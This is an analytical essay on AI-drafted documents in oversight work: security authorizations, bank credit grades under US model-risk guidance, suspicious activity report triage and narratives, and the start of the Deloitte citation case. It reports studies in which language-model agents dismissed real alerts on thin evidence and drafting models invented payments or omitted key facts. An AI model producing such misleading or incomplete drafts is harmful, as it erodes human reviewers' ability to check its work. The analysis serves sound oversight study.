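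Her evidence that the process is slow and inconsistent is fairly persuasive, though hard to quantify. She found no government figures on how long authorizations take, so she relied on documents and the experience of people who work in the authorization system, mostly the military's. An internal survey by a cybersecurity firm found timelines of up to 36 months across 20 projects. None of this shows how often insecure systems are authorized, which one would need to know to compare today's assessors with an AI tool.

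Carroll's proposals cover both documents and tests, and the case for automating tests is much stronger. If today's paperwork does little for security, producing it faster will not improve security directly. Carroll reasonably replies that engineers would have more time for real problems. But officials now use a package's tidiness as a clue that the team was careful. That clue is weak even when tidiness takes effort, and AI drafting would remove almost all of its value because a language model can tidy any package.

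For testing, she proposes AI red teams, which are AI agents that attack a system as friendly hackers would. Each system would first have to meet a published set of critical controls. The agents would then test it for as long as it is in use, replacing much of the remaining checklist. If an agent logged in to a copy of the payroll system with a clerk's password and changed an employee's bank details, that would show that the severity rating was wrong, however it had been justified. A failed attack would prove less, because the agent might have missed the right account.

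### Auditing the tools instead of the systems

Carroll accepts that her proposals carry risks. AI systems make mistakes, and a tool that gathers vulnerability reports from across the government would be an attractive target for spies. She also names automation bias and cognitive off-loading, in which people hand mental work to a tool and stop doing it themselves. She asks for phased introduction and continuous human oversight. One of her proposals would have AI agents collect security assessments from across the government, and she would permanently exclude the systems that control nuclear weapons from it.

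Her main answer is that the present process has similar faults, because assessors already rely on checklists when they don't understand a technology. She would retrain compliance staff to govern and audit AI tools, so they would no longer have to master every technology. A few people with deep technical knowledge would still train the models and check their output.

This could work well for measuring how good a tool is. A small group of experts could plant 100 known weaknesses in test systems and count how many the tool finds and how often it gets the severity right. Other staff could run such tests regularly without being experts in every product. The government would then know how well its AI assessors perform, which, according to Carroll, it does not know about its human assessors.

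The authorizing official, however, has to judge one system. Suppose audits show that a tool gets 98% of severity ratings right, and a package contains 300 findings. About six ratings will be wrong, and the official cannot tell which. The accuracy figure might even make the official less likely to question any single finding, although one bad error could matter more than the other 299 findings together.

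The official usually resolves a doubt by asking someone. NIST notes that they may need to talk to the assessor or the system's owner to understand the risk thoroughly. An assessor who has tested the payroll system can tell the official who uses the old accounts, or can find out, whereas someone who has audited the AI tool alone can say only how often it is right about accounts in general. The system's owner may know more, but also wants the system approved.

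Under Carroll's plan, the official would keep all their formal authority and might receive better evidence about attacks. But they could lose independent people whose first-hand knowledge of the system gives them a reason to disagree with a draft. According to Carroll, such people are already scarce, so the loss may be smaller than it sounds. Agencies could limit it by having experienced assessors directly test some randomly chosen systems each year and record a severity for each weakness before seeing the AI draft. This would show how often the tool is wrong on real systems and keep some assessors in practice.

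## Credit risk ratings in banks and the rules on models

A bank that lends to a business gives the loan an internal risk grade that reflects how likely the borrower is to default, or stop paying. A credit officer approves the grade and the loan, much as an authorizing official approves a federal computer system. But a credit grade stands for a number, so the cost of a wrong grade is fairly easy to estimate.

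Banks also have long experience testing the statistical models behind these grades. From 2011, US regulators gave them detailed guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text.

### How a business loan gets its grade

Practice varies between banks, but the grade for a mid-sized company typically goes through four stages.

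1. An analyst enters the company's accounts into a financial model, which weighs figures such as debt relative to annual earnings. Many models also use a few scores that the analyst chooses, for example for the quality of management. The model produces a provisional grade that corresponds to a probability of default over the next year.
2. The analyst writes a credit memo. It describes the business, its market, what could go wrong and how the bank would get its money back, and it recommends a grade and terms for the loan.
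3. A credit officer, whose pay should not depend on winning the client, reads the memo and approves or refuses the loan. The officer can also override the model by replacing its grade with a better or worse one and giving a reason. A committee usually decides on the largest loans.
4. Some time later, loan review staff who are independent of the lenders take a sample of loans and grade them again. If they find a grade too generous, the bank may have to downgrade the loan and set aside more money for losses.

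Overrides let banks account for information that a model lacks. A rating based only on last year's accounts, for example, won't reflect the bankruptcy of the borrower's largest customer last week. But a lender who hopes to make the loan can also use an override to get around an unwelcome grade, so banks ask for a written reason.

### What one grade is worth

A loan's expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default times the amount owed. Suppose a bank is considering a $10 million loan to a food distributor. It expects to lose 45% of the amount owed if the company defaults, and to earn $100,000 a year from the loan after funding and running costs.

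| | Grade 5 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default in a year | 1% | 2.5% |
| Expected loss | $45,000 | $112,500 |
| Income before losses | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Income after expected loss | $55,000 | −$12,500 |

A loan worth making at grade 5 may not be worth making at the same price at grade 6, so whoever chooses the grade has largely decided whether to take the risk.

The $67,500 difference in expected loss does not appear in any single year's results for this loan. The distributor will probably pay on time, and the bank will lose nothing. If the distributor defaults, the bank will lose $4.5 million, but one default would not prove that grade 5 was wrong, because one in a hundred grade 5 borrowers is expected to default each year.

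### How a memo can move the grade

Suppose the financial model puts the distributor at grade 6 because its profit fell by a third. An AI tool then reads the accounts and the company's presentation to lenders, and drafts the memo, which attributes the fall to a one-off warehouse move. The credit officer finds this sensible, overrides the model's grade to 5 and copies the explanation into the box for reasons.

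The explanation came from the presentation, which the company wrote to get the loan. The AI draft leaves out a note to the accounts disclosing that a supermarket chain that buys 40% of the distributor's goods can leave in 14 months.

An officer who overrides the financial model's grade may be following an AI draft. The bank's records can still look like evidence of independent judgment, because they show a model's grade, a human override and a written reason. Banks often monitor how frequently staff override the financial model, but this rate could rise even as officers contribute less of their own judgment. The rate at which officers override the AI drafts would be more informative, if the bank has kept the drafts.

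The draft can also influence the rating before the model runs. If it describes the managers as experienced and cautious, the analyst might score them four out of five instead of three, and the extra point might be enough for the model to produce grade 5 by itself. There is then no override to examine. The bank may have tested the model thoroughly, and the model's arithmetic is correct.

The obvious check, comparing grades with later defaults, is slow. Suppose officers upgrade 200 similar loans from grade 6 to grade 5 because of AI-drafted memos. About two should default in the first year if the upgrades were right, and about five if they were all wrong. Even in the second case, there is roughly a one in eight chance of two defaults or fewer, assuming that defaults are independent. The bank could therefore understate its expected losses by $13.5 million a year without seeing an unusual number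 of defaults.

Loan reviewers can find the mistake sooner if they go back to the accounts. The memo is usually the easiest document in the file to read, but a reviewer who starts with it will learn about the warehouse move and may never look for the supermarket contract.

### Effective challenge before and after April 2026

The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depended on competence, incentives and influence. For example, someone who notices that a model for predicting defaults was built without data from a recession needs to understand why that matters, have nothing to gain from keeping quiet, and have enough standing to make the bank change the model.

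On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks and published its version as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge almost intact and calls for challengers with expertise, enough independence and the standing to get changes made. It also still describes testing a model before its first use, comparing its results with real outcomes and monitoring it afterwards.

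Other parts are looser. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also apply to smaller banks with complicated models. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticize banks solely for failing to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve adds in a footnote that supervisors may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

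Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

This exclusion changes less for credit memos than it may seem to, because both versions of the guidance define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a memo is mostly words. In 2025, a bank could have argued that its drafting tool was not a model. A supervisor might have replied that SR 11-7 counted the component that reports results to users as part of a model, but the dispute would have been hard to settle.

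The exclusion matters more if the tool proposes the grade. SR 11-7 covered methods with qualitative inputs as long as the output was quantitative, so a language model that produced "2.5%" from the distributor's file would probably have counted as a model. SR 26-2 excludes the same tool because it is generative, whatever its output. The guidance describes how to test the financial model that produced grade 6, but does not cover the AI system whose output persuaded the officer to overrule that grade.

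### What governs an AI-drafted memo now

SR 26-2 leaves controls on the tools it excludes to each bank's own risk management. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems. It covers credit decisions and gives national banks a further indication of what supervisors may look for.

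The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC considers that some of the old principles may still be instructive for these systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

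The OCC suggests that controls should depend on how much harm a failure could do, and it ranks uses in four tiers. AI-drafted credit memos are hard to place in these tiers because they could count as either drafting or underwriting. The OCC gives "internal drafting assistance" as an example of a use that could carry less risk than a simple program with authority to start payments. But its examples for the second-highest tier include AI-assisted underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to lend), according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

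A tool that drafts credit memos could be classed as either drafting or underwriting. A bank has an incentive to call it drafting, because that puts it in a lower tier with fewer controls. Mayer Brown quotes a passage that helps to decide between the two labels, which says a use approved for internal research may need another review before it becomes "decision-relevant". A credit memo is relevant to a decision from the start, since its purpose is to help someone decide about a loan. Underwriting is therefore the more accurate label, even if the tool's memos never include a grade.

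The OCC also wants human review to be substantive. A reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or change an output, and approving large numbers of outputs may weaken the review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). These conditions resemble effective challenge under SR 11-7, which relied on specialists who could spend weeks on one model, but a credit officer would have to challenge each memo in the time available for that loan.

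Testing the tool itself is harder than testing a financial model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose suppliers change them. Given the same file twice, the tool might mention the supermarket contract in one memo and omit it from the other. A bank could run the file 50 times and count the omissions, then repeat the test after each update.

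The framework also suggests keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. It is unclear whether a paragraph in a draft memo counts as an AI action, let alone a significant one. If a bank decides that it doesn't, the bank may keep only the final memo, and an auditor could not tell who first called the fall in profit a one-off.

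Many banks will buy such a tool from a supplier. A bank that outsources generally remains accountable for the risks, according to Greenberg Traurig. The regulators have proposed a replacement for their 2023 guidance on suppliers and took comments on it until 16 November 2026. It would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or the alternatives are limited, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. A bank that can't see how a supplier's tool selects facts for a memo could then formally accept the risk this creates, in addition to the risk of each loan.

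The OCC's framework does not cover state-chartered banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Room to experiment, or a gap

When the regulators excluded generative AI in April, they promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on how banks use it. Regulators use such requests to collect views before deciding whether to make rules. The request was still only planned in June, according to The Daily Record (2026), and seems not to have appeared by the end of November. The FDIC has published its own request for information, but it is about examinations of banks' information technology.

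The regulators have meanwhile been asking banks, among other things, whether humans remain involved in key decisions and whether the banks can track and audit what AI agents decide, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

One can read the exclusion as room to experiment. SR 11-7 was written for statistical models, which give the same answer to the same inputs and change only when the bank changes them. Applying those rules to language models might produce a lot of paperwork and few useful tests. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC, in a separate request similar in spirit, asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from well-controlled experiments. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template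 for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure banks run these systems safely.

Others see a gap in the guidance. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that regulators left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The gap may also widen, because the OCC itself expected that banks might extend generative AI to "material financial decisions", as Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) noted in May.

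Under either reading, supervisors can still act against unsafe lending, whether a person or a language model wrote the memo, so banks cannot ignore the risk. The exclusion also matters less than it would have under stricter guidance, since a bank faces no criticism merely for departing from SR 26-2, even where it applies. The exclusion's main effect is to remove a shared description of good testing.

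For memo tools, the gap seems to be the bigger problem. Experiments need someone to measure the results, and a bank that has classed its tool as drafting assistance has little reason to measure how the tool affects its grades. A cautious bank could have the tool write new memos for 100 loans graded years ago, ask officers who don't know the outcomes to grade the loans from those memos, and compare the new grades with the original ones. The US guidance doesn't prohibit or specifically require such a test.

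### Named managers in the UK, and Singapore's proposal

The UK holds individual senior managers accountable through the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators approve the people who hold the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

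The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of UK banks, used this regime in 2023 against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. The bank's move to a new computer system had failed in 2018 and locked customers out of their accounts. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, partly because he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A chief risk officer who accepted a supplier's word that its memo tool was accurate could face a similar complaint.

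UK rules on models are also broader, because the PRA's model risk principles allow a model's output to be qualitative. The principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks would find it harder to argue that a memo-writing tool is not a model just because it produces words. Each bank must also make a senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk, so the PRA can ask a named person why the bank classified the tool as it did.

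However, the regime usually reaches the chief risk officer and not the credit officer who chose grade 5 for the distributor. The chief risk officer may be able to show reasonable steps by pointing to a policy, training and regular tests, even if officers approve most drafts unread. Still, the chief risk officer is in a better position than the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone, because a senior manager can hire more reviewers or switch the tool off. In the US, according to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework mentions accountable executives and owners for each use of AI, but only as an option for banks.

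In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specifically on AI, which cover generative AI and AI agents. It took comments until 31 January 2026, so the details may differ in a final version. Under the proposal, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

It is useful for a bank to assess how much it relies on a tool that helps draft credit memos. A tool that only formats tables and one that writes explanations officers routinely copy into the reasons box may both count as drafting tools, but the bank relies far more on the second. To measure that reliance, the bank would need to know how often officers change the explanations.

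### When supervisors rate the banks

Bank supervisors also give ratings. US examiners rate each bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) on its capital, loan quality, management and several other factors, and then give it an overall rating. A poor rating can lead to closer supervision and limits on what the bank may do. Examiners read thousands of pages and write up their findings, so an AI draft could influence their rating much as it influences a credit officer's grade.

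The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that financial regulators used AI for tasks such as spotting errors and unusual figures in banks' reports, and that staff used the results to inform their decisions. The European Central Bank has described Athena, which helps its supervisors search and analyse large numbers of supervisory documents. Assure Assist gives UK project reviewers similar help with reading. Neither the US nor the European account describes a language model that proposes a bank's rating.

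The OCC has disclosed one use of AI in drafting, for guidance rather than a rating. In a footnote to its November framework, it says that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The disclosure is welcome, but it does not identify the human, the AI-generated passages or the reviewer's changes. If a credit memo carried the same disclosure, an examiner would have good reason to ask for all three.

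## Suspicious activity reports: the decision to file and the drafted narrative

When banks suspect that a customer is handling criminal money, they have to tell the authorities in a suspicious activity report, a confidential document that explains what the customer did and why it looked wrong. Bank staff have to decide whether to file a report and write the narrative, and language models can now help with both.

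Overly generous loan grades eventually show up as defaults, but a bank that closes the wrong alert may never hear about the customer's crimes.

### From an alert to a report

US examiners inspect banks' defences against money laundering using a manual published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). According to its chapter on suspicious activity reports, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the work in a large bank runs roughly as follows.

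1. Software or an employee notices unusual activity. The example is again the market trader who pays in cash five times in a week, here between $9,000 and $9,800 each day. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and it is illegal to split up cash to stay under that limit.
2. An analyst carries out triage, a quick first look, and either closes the alert or passes it on.
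3. An investigator studies the account, the customer's file and outside sources such as news reports, then recommends whether to file. The investigator does not have to prove a crime, which is a job for law enforcement.
4. A final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee, files a report or closes the case.
5. Someone writes the narrative, the part of the report that explains what happened and why it is suspicious.
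6. The bank submits the report electronically to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It has 30 days from the point at which it has reason to suspect the customer, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

Deposits near $10,000, like the trader's, do not by themselves require a report, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators. The bank must also have reason to suspect that the trader is avoiding the limit, so the decision depends on whether a market stall could plausibly take in that much cash. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's process rather than individual decisions.

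### The officer who decides

In a US bank, the accountable person is usually the Bank Secrecy Act officer, who runs the bank's compliance with the main US law against money laundering. *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda, 2021) considers a case in which the business unit that knows the customer thinks a report is unnecessary, but the officer thinks the bank should file one. The officer decides, because the job requires authority, and independence from the people who earn money from the customer.

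UK law places more responsibility on one individual. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect money laundering report it internally to a nominated officer, who decides whether to send a report to the National Crime Agency. A nominated officer who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. This law holds the person who made the decision accountable, while UK rules on credit ratings mostly apply to a chief risk officer who never saw the loan.

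However, the offence covers only information that reaches the nominated officer through an internal report. If an analyst closes the trader's alert at triage, the officer never hears of it. The most carefully assigned responsibility in the chain therefore applies only to cases that somebody has already found suspicious.

### What a closed alert leaves behind

Authorities can ask a bank for the evidence behind a filed report, and they may notice that the narrative is wrong. If the bank wrongly closes an alert, however, they receive no report, and the only trace may be an entry in the bank's own system.

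FinCEN wrote in its 2025 answers that US banks have no duty to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually be enough for those that choose to. According to Mondaq, Treasury under secretary Hurley had acknowledged the industry's complaint that regulators expected increasingly onerous records of these decisions.

The change fits poorly with older practice. The FFIEC still lists documenting decisions not to file among the procedures examiners should look for, although its manual now refers examiners to the newer answers. *New SAR guidance*, from the accounting and consulting firm Wipfli, notes that regulators have ordered numerous banks to improve these records after finding failures.

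The rules on keeping evidence are also stricter for decisions to file than for decisions not to file. Banks must keep a filed report's supporting documentation for five years, and the FFIEC defines this as all records that helped the bank determine that it had to file. An AI summary that led an officer to report the trader seems to fit this definition. If the same summary had led an analyst to close the alert, it would fall outside the definition, although an auditor would have more reason to want it.

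A language model can write a reason for closing an alert in seconds, which could mostly resolve the complaint about paperwork, but such a note would be little evidence of human judgement. Banks may also prefer to keep fewer records. Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of fraud alerts and review decisions may affect lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released an elderly customer's money.

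### Deciding before or after the draft

In the simplest arrangement, the analyst decides to file before the AI system writes the narrative. The analyst has looked at the trader's account, found that the stall opens only on Saturdays, and decided that five weekday deposits make no sense. The tool turns the analyst's notes and the list of transactions into a few paragraphs. It may get a date or an amount wrong, but the analyst can check these against the account, and the tool did not influence the analyst's suspicion.

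The analyst decided before seeing a draft, but that protection may not extend to the officer. If the bank drafts the narrative before the officer's final decision, the officer has to decide whether to disagree with a polished account of wrongdoing.

In the other arrangement, the AI system summarises the alert and estimates how suspicious it is, and then the analyst decides. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes such a system, which proposes an outcome for each alert, cites the evidence, states its uncertainty and identifies missing facts that would change its recommendation. For the trader, it might recommend closing the alert but add that proof of weekday trading would matter, which gives the analyst something specific to check. The paper argues that the system better supports investigators, who remain accountable for the outcome.

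The software company Tookitaki advertises an assistant that sorts and summarises alerts and helps prepare reports, and claims that AI can cut investigation work by up to 90%. In PYMNTS's *Australia Warns That AI Could Accelerate Financial Crime* (2026), a co-founder of Flagright, another software company, describes "digital investigators" that follow a bank's procedures autonomously in a few seconds. These are sales claims, and a large cut in work is useful only if the tools close the right alerts.

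Suppose the tool gives the market trader a suspicion score of 12 out of 100 and writes that cash deposits are normal for the trade. The analyst has 60 alerts to clear in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes for each, and that workload alone makes a thorough check of every low score unlikely. The summary also leaves out the opening hours, which are in a form the customer filled in two years ago. An analyst who starts from the transactions might wonder about the weekdays and look for the form, but one who starts from a score of 12 has little reason to.

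Closing an alert should require at least as much evidence as escalating it, because nobody later in the process will catch a wrongly closed alert. AI systems do not necessarily apply this standard. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents on 1,247 cybersecurity alerts from a simulated company network during a four-day attack. The agents did not consistently investigate more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. They were also more likely to dismiss a real attack when their searches returned no records, as though missing records were evidence that no attack had occurred. Having a model review its own conclusion within the same context did more harm than good.

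The study's remedy is a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it in a separate context, and a third weighs the two against the evidence. Dismissals require stronger evidence, and the system keeps the investigation's history in a ledger that nobody can overwrite. Money laundering is a different problem, because a bank's customers often have innocent reasons for unusual transactions that no database records. But a bank could still require stronger evidence for closing alerts without adopting the software.

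### Co-Investigator AI

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of a tool for this work. The team first gave case data directly to general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models wrote coherent narratives for simple cases, but when a case had several suspects and a long list of transactions, they invented interactions and payments despite instructions not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time the models had saved. Those models are now old, but the result explains why the team split the work between many smaller components, which it calls agents.

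1. A first layer turns the alert, the transactions and the customer's records into structured summaries. A privacy filter then masks names and other sensitive details before any outside language model receives them.
2. A crime-type agent looks for warning signs and uses statistical models to rank the possible crimes, such as fraud against the elderly or the use of money mules (people who pass on stolen money through their own accounts).
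3. A planning agent chooses which specialist agents to run. There are seven, covering fraudulent transactions, unusual volumes, risky countries, customers' messages, odd locations, compromised accounts and disputed payments. Another agent searches news reports and sanctions lists.
4. A narrative agent combines the results into a draft, with its reasoning and confidence scores.
5. A validation agent checks the draft. It compares amounts, dates, places and identities with the original data, looks for conflicts with the specialist agents' findings, and checks that the required elements are present.
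6. The investigator edits the draft, and the system uses the changes to improve later versions.

The validation agent is a sensible defence against invented payments, because a program can look up whether a $9,400 deposit exists. It is weaker against omissions. If the first layer drops the form with the trader's opening hours, and none of the specialists checks for them, the draft will still match all the data available to the validation agent. The system also compares drafts with previously approved narratives, which makes them more consistent but could repeat an old misunderstanding about what makes a customer suspicious.

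Naik and colleagues reject an "approve-and-go" process and expect investigators to refine each draft. But their system turns a raw alert into a narrative of a crime, and the paper describes no separate step where a person decides whether to file. An investigator who opens the trader's case would find the suspicion already written up. The edits would show how much the investigator changed the wording, but not whether they seriously considered closing the case.

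### A 61% time saving that nobody timed

In the first of two evaluations, Naik and colleagues compared the tool's drafts with narratives that investigators had written. They scored the drafts using fixed rules and another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe the scores as consistently high but give no figures.

In the second, six experienced investigators at a large financial technology company rated the drafts and the agents from 1 to 5. The paper divides each average by five and reports it as a percentage.

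| What the investigators rated | Average rating out of 5 | Published percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the narrative | 3.52 | 70% |
| Gain in efficiency | 3.06 | 61% |
| Analysis of transactions | 3.50 | 70% |
| Assessment of risky countries | 3.80 | 76% |
| Detection of odd locations | 5.00 | 100% |

The paper's conclusion claims, based on the second row, that the tool saves investigators "around 61%" of their time. That figure is a rating of 3.06 out of 5 converted to a percentage, and nobody appears to have measured the time saved. On a scale from 1 to 5, 3.06 is barely above the midpoint, and by the same arithmetic a tool that every investigator gave the lowest rating would have saved 20% of their time. The 100% for odd locations, which the paper calls perfect accuracy, means only that the raters gave full marks.

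The paper does not report the number of drafts, the share that contained errors, or any comparison with investigators working without the tool. A timed comparison would have been fairly easy to run. Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of a report take 25 to 315 minutes, so even a small trial would show a large saving on the longer cases. The paper lists comprehensive audit trails for each agent as future work, so an examiner could not yet count on tracing a sentence back through the system.

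### Newer tests of the narratives

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) comes closer to measuring errors. Three language models explained 20 alerts about confirmed money mules, and independent evaluators scored the explanations without knowing which model had written them. The most accurate model averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The model that listed the most warning signs was less accurate, and a busy reviewer might well mistake its longer list for a more careful one.

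Many of the mistakes concerned SHAP values, which estimate how much each fact contributed to a detection model's score. The language models exaggerated these values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out. An officer would probably notice a deposit of $94,000 in a market trader's account, but would find it much harder to spot a contribution score of 0.8 in place of 0.08.

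All 20 customers were money mules, so every explanation supported the correct conclusion. The test could not show what the models write about an innocent customer, the case in which a persuasive narrative does the most damage. Twenty alerts are also too few to estimate how often rare errors occur.

*SCAFDS* (2026), a design for detecting fraud between banks, tries to prevent unsupported statements by requiring each assertion in the narrative to correspond to a SHAP value above a set threshold. A reader can then trace a sentence about a suspicious payment to a number in the detection model. This would make invented payments much rarer. But a SHAP value measures how much a factor contributed to the flag, not whether the customer did anything wrong. An innocent explanation outside the model's data, such as the sale of a van for cash, has no SHAP value, so the rule could keep it out of the narrative.

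### AUSTRAC's warning and the incentive to over-file

Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, has told banks to be more careful with AI-written reports. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*, which draws on a story in *The Australian*, says that AUSTRAC officials met several banks and reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. The account of the meetings comes from unnamed industry sources. AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said on the record that the agency does not want a flood of low-quality reports full of data but with little intelligence value, and that banks might be sending large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties.

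The problem predates language models. Australian institutions' suspicious matter reports, the local equivalent of suspicious activity reports, rose by 258% in about three years from mid-2017 (Byrne, 2020, *AUSTRAC reports 258% increase in reporting*). i-AML links the rise to fear of fines. The regulator, AUSTRAC, had accused Commonwealth Bank of more than 50,000 breaches, including failing to deliver 149 of these reports, and later obtained a A$1.3 billion penalty from Westpac.

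A bank that fails to report a criminal risks a fine, whereas an unnecessary report takes some staff time. The FFIEC explains that US law protects the bank from civil liability to the customer over a report and bars it from telling the customer that the report exists. The customer therefore can't contest the report, although repeated reports may lead the bank to consider closing the account. US examiners should not criticise an isolated failure to file if the bank followed a sound process in good faith. This ought to reduce the fear of being penalised for not filing, but a bank can't be sure in advance how a regulator will judge its process.

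The staff time needed to write reports used to limit over-filing, and AI drafting removes much of that limit. Suppose that missing a criminal whom the authorities later catch costs a bank $100,000 on average, and that writing a report costs $120 of an investigator's time. On cost alone, the bank gains by filing whenever the chance of such a case exceeds 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. If an AI draft cuts the cost to $20, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The authorities would then receive many more reports, even though the bank is no more suspicious of its customers, and would still have to find the useful ones.

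The authority that receives the reports can also automate its reading. AUSTRAC asks for simple language and normal capitalisation in reports partly because they help its text-analysis tools. If one program expands a list of transactions into a narrative and another program condenses it, the list alone might have been more useful to both the filer and the authority.

An increase in reports can be an improvement. AUSTRAC found that 98% of wealth management businesses filed no suspicious matter reports in 2025, and called the level of reporting alarmingly low. It wants more reports from firms that are not looking for suspicious activity, and fewer reports with little useful information from banks that file defensively. The number of reports a bank files doesn't show whether it has improved its detection or just bought a drafting tool.

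### What US authorities encourage, and the banks' case

US authorities have put more emphasis on adopting AI. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the proposal would encourage innovative work that produces demonstrable results, including through "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools". FinCEN's director would consider a bank's use of such tools when deciding whether to support significant enforcement action, according to Mondaq. The law firm Pillsbury notes that FinCEN also aims to remove disincentives to using AI. FinCEN took comments until 9 June 2026, and the rule would take effect 12 months after a final version is issued.

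This is closer to AUSTRAC's position than it looks. According to FinCEN's announcement of the 2025 answers, FinCEN also wants banks to give law enforcement highly useful information, and the Treasury wants them to spend less effort on low-value activity. Canadian banks make a similar complaint about their own system. Their trade association argues that money laundering convictions have fallen despite a surge in reports, according to AML Intelligence. The fall could have other causes, but it gives little support to the idea that more reports catch more criminals.

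The banks have a reasonable case for AI. Naik and colleagues report that investigators often spend several hours on one narrative, copying figures between spreadsheets and case systems, and that the quality varies with the writer's experience and workload. Investigators could use the time saved on copying to find out where the trader's money came from. Criminals are also using AI to fabricate identities, forge documents and disguise the proceeds of scams, according to AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, quoted by PYMNTS. A bank that investigates by hand may fall behind them.

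These arguments are strongest for gathering evidence and for writing the narrative after a person has decided to file. They are weaker for scoring alerts before the analyst sees them, where the savings come mainly from people examining some alerts less closely. Regulators' guidance on models is little help in testing such scores, since SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and regulators have withdrawn their earlier statement on models for anti-money-laundering work.

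A bank could still test its tool fairly cheaply by drawing 300 closed alerts at random each quarter and giving them to investigators who have not seen the AI summary, the score or the first analyst's decision. If 1% of all closed alerts had been closed wrongly, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly closed alert. FinCEN could ask for the results before giving a bank credit for using AI.

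## Deloitte's report to the Australian government: undisclosed AI drafting

In August 2025 an academic read a report that the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte had written for Australia's employment department, and found that it cited works that did not exist. The government had published the report, so anyone could read it, unlike a bank's closed alerts. Deloitte had used AI tools on the report and told the department about only some of them. Both sides' letters have since been released under freedom of information law, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

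### What the department bought

Australia uses the Targeted Compliance Framework to automate penalties for people on welfare who miss obligations such as looking for work. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for nearly A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to check whether the system's software matched the law and the department's policy. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page Final Report dated 4 July, which the department published within weeks.

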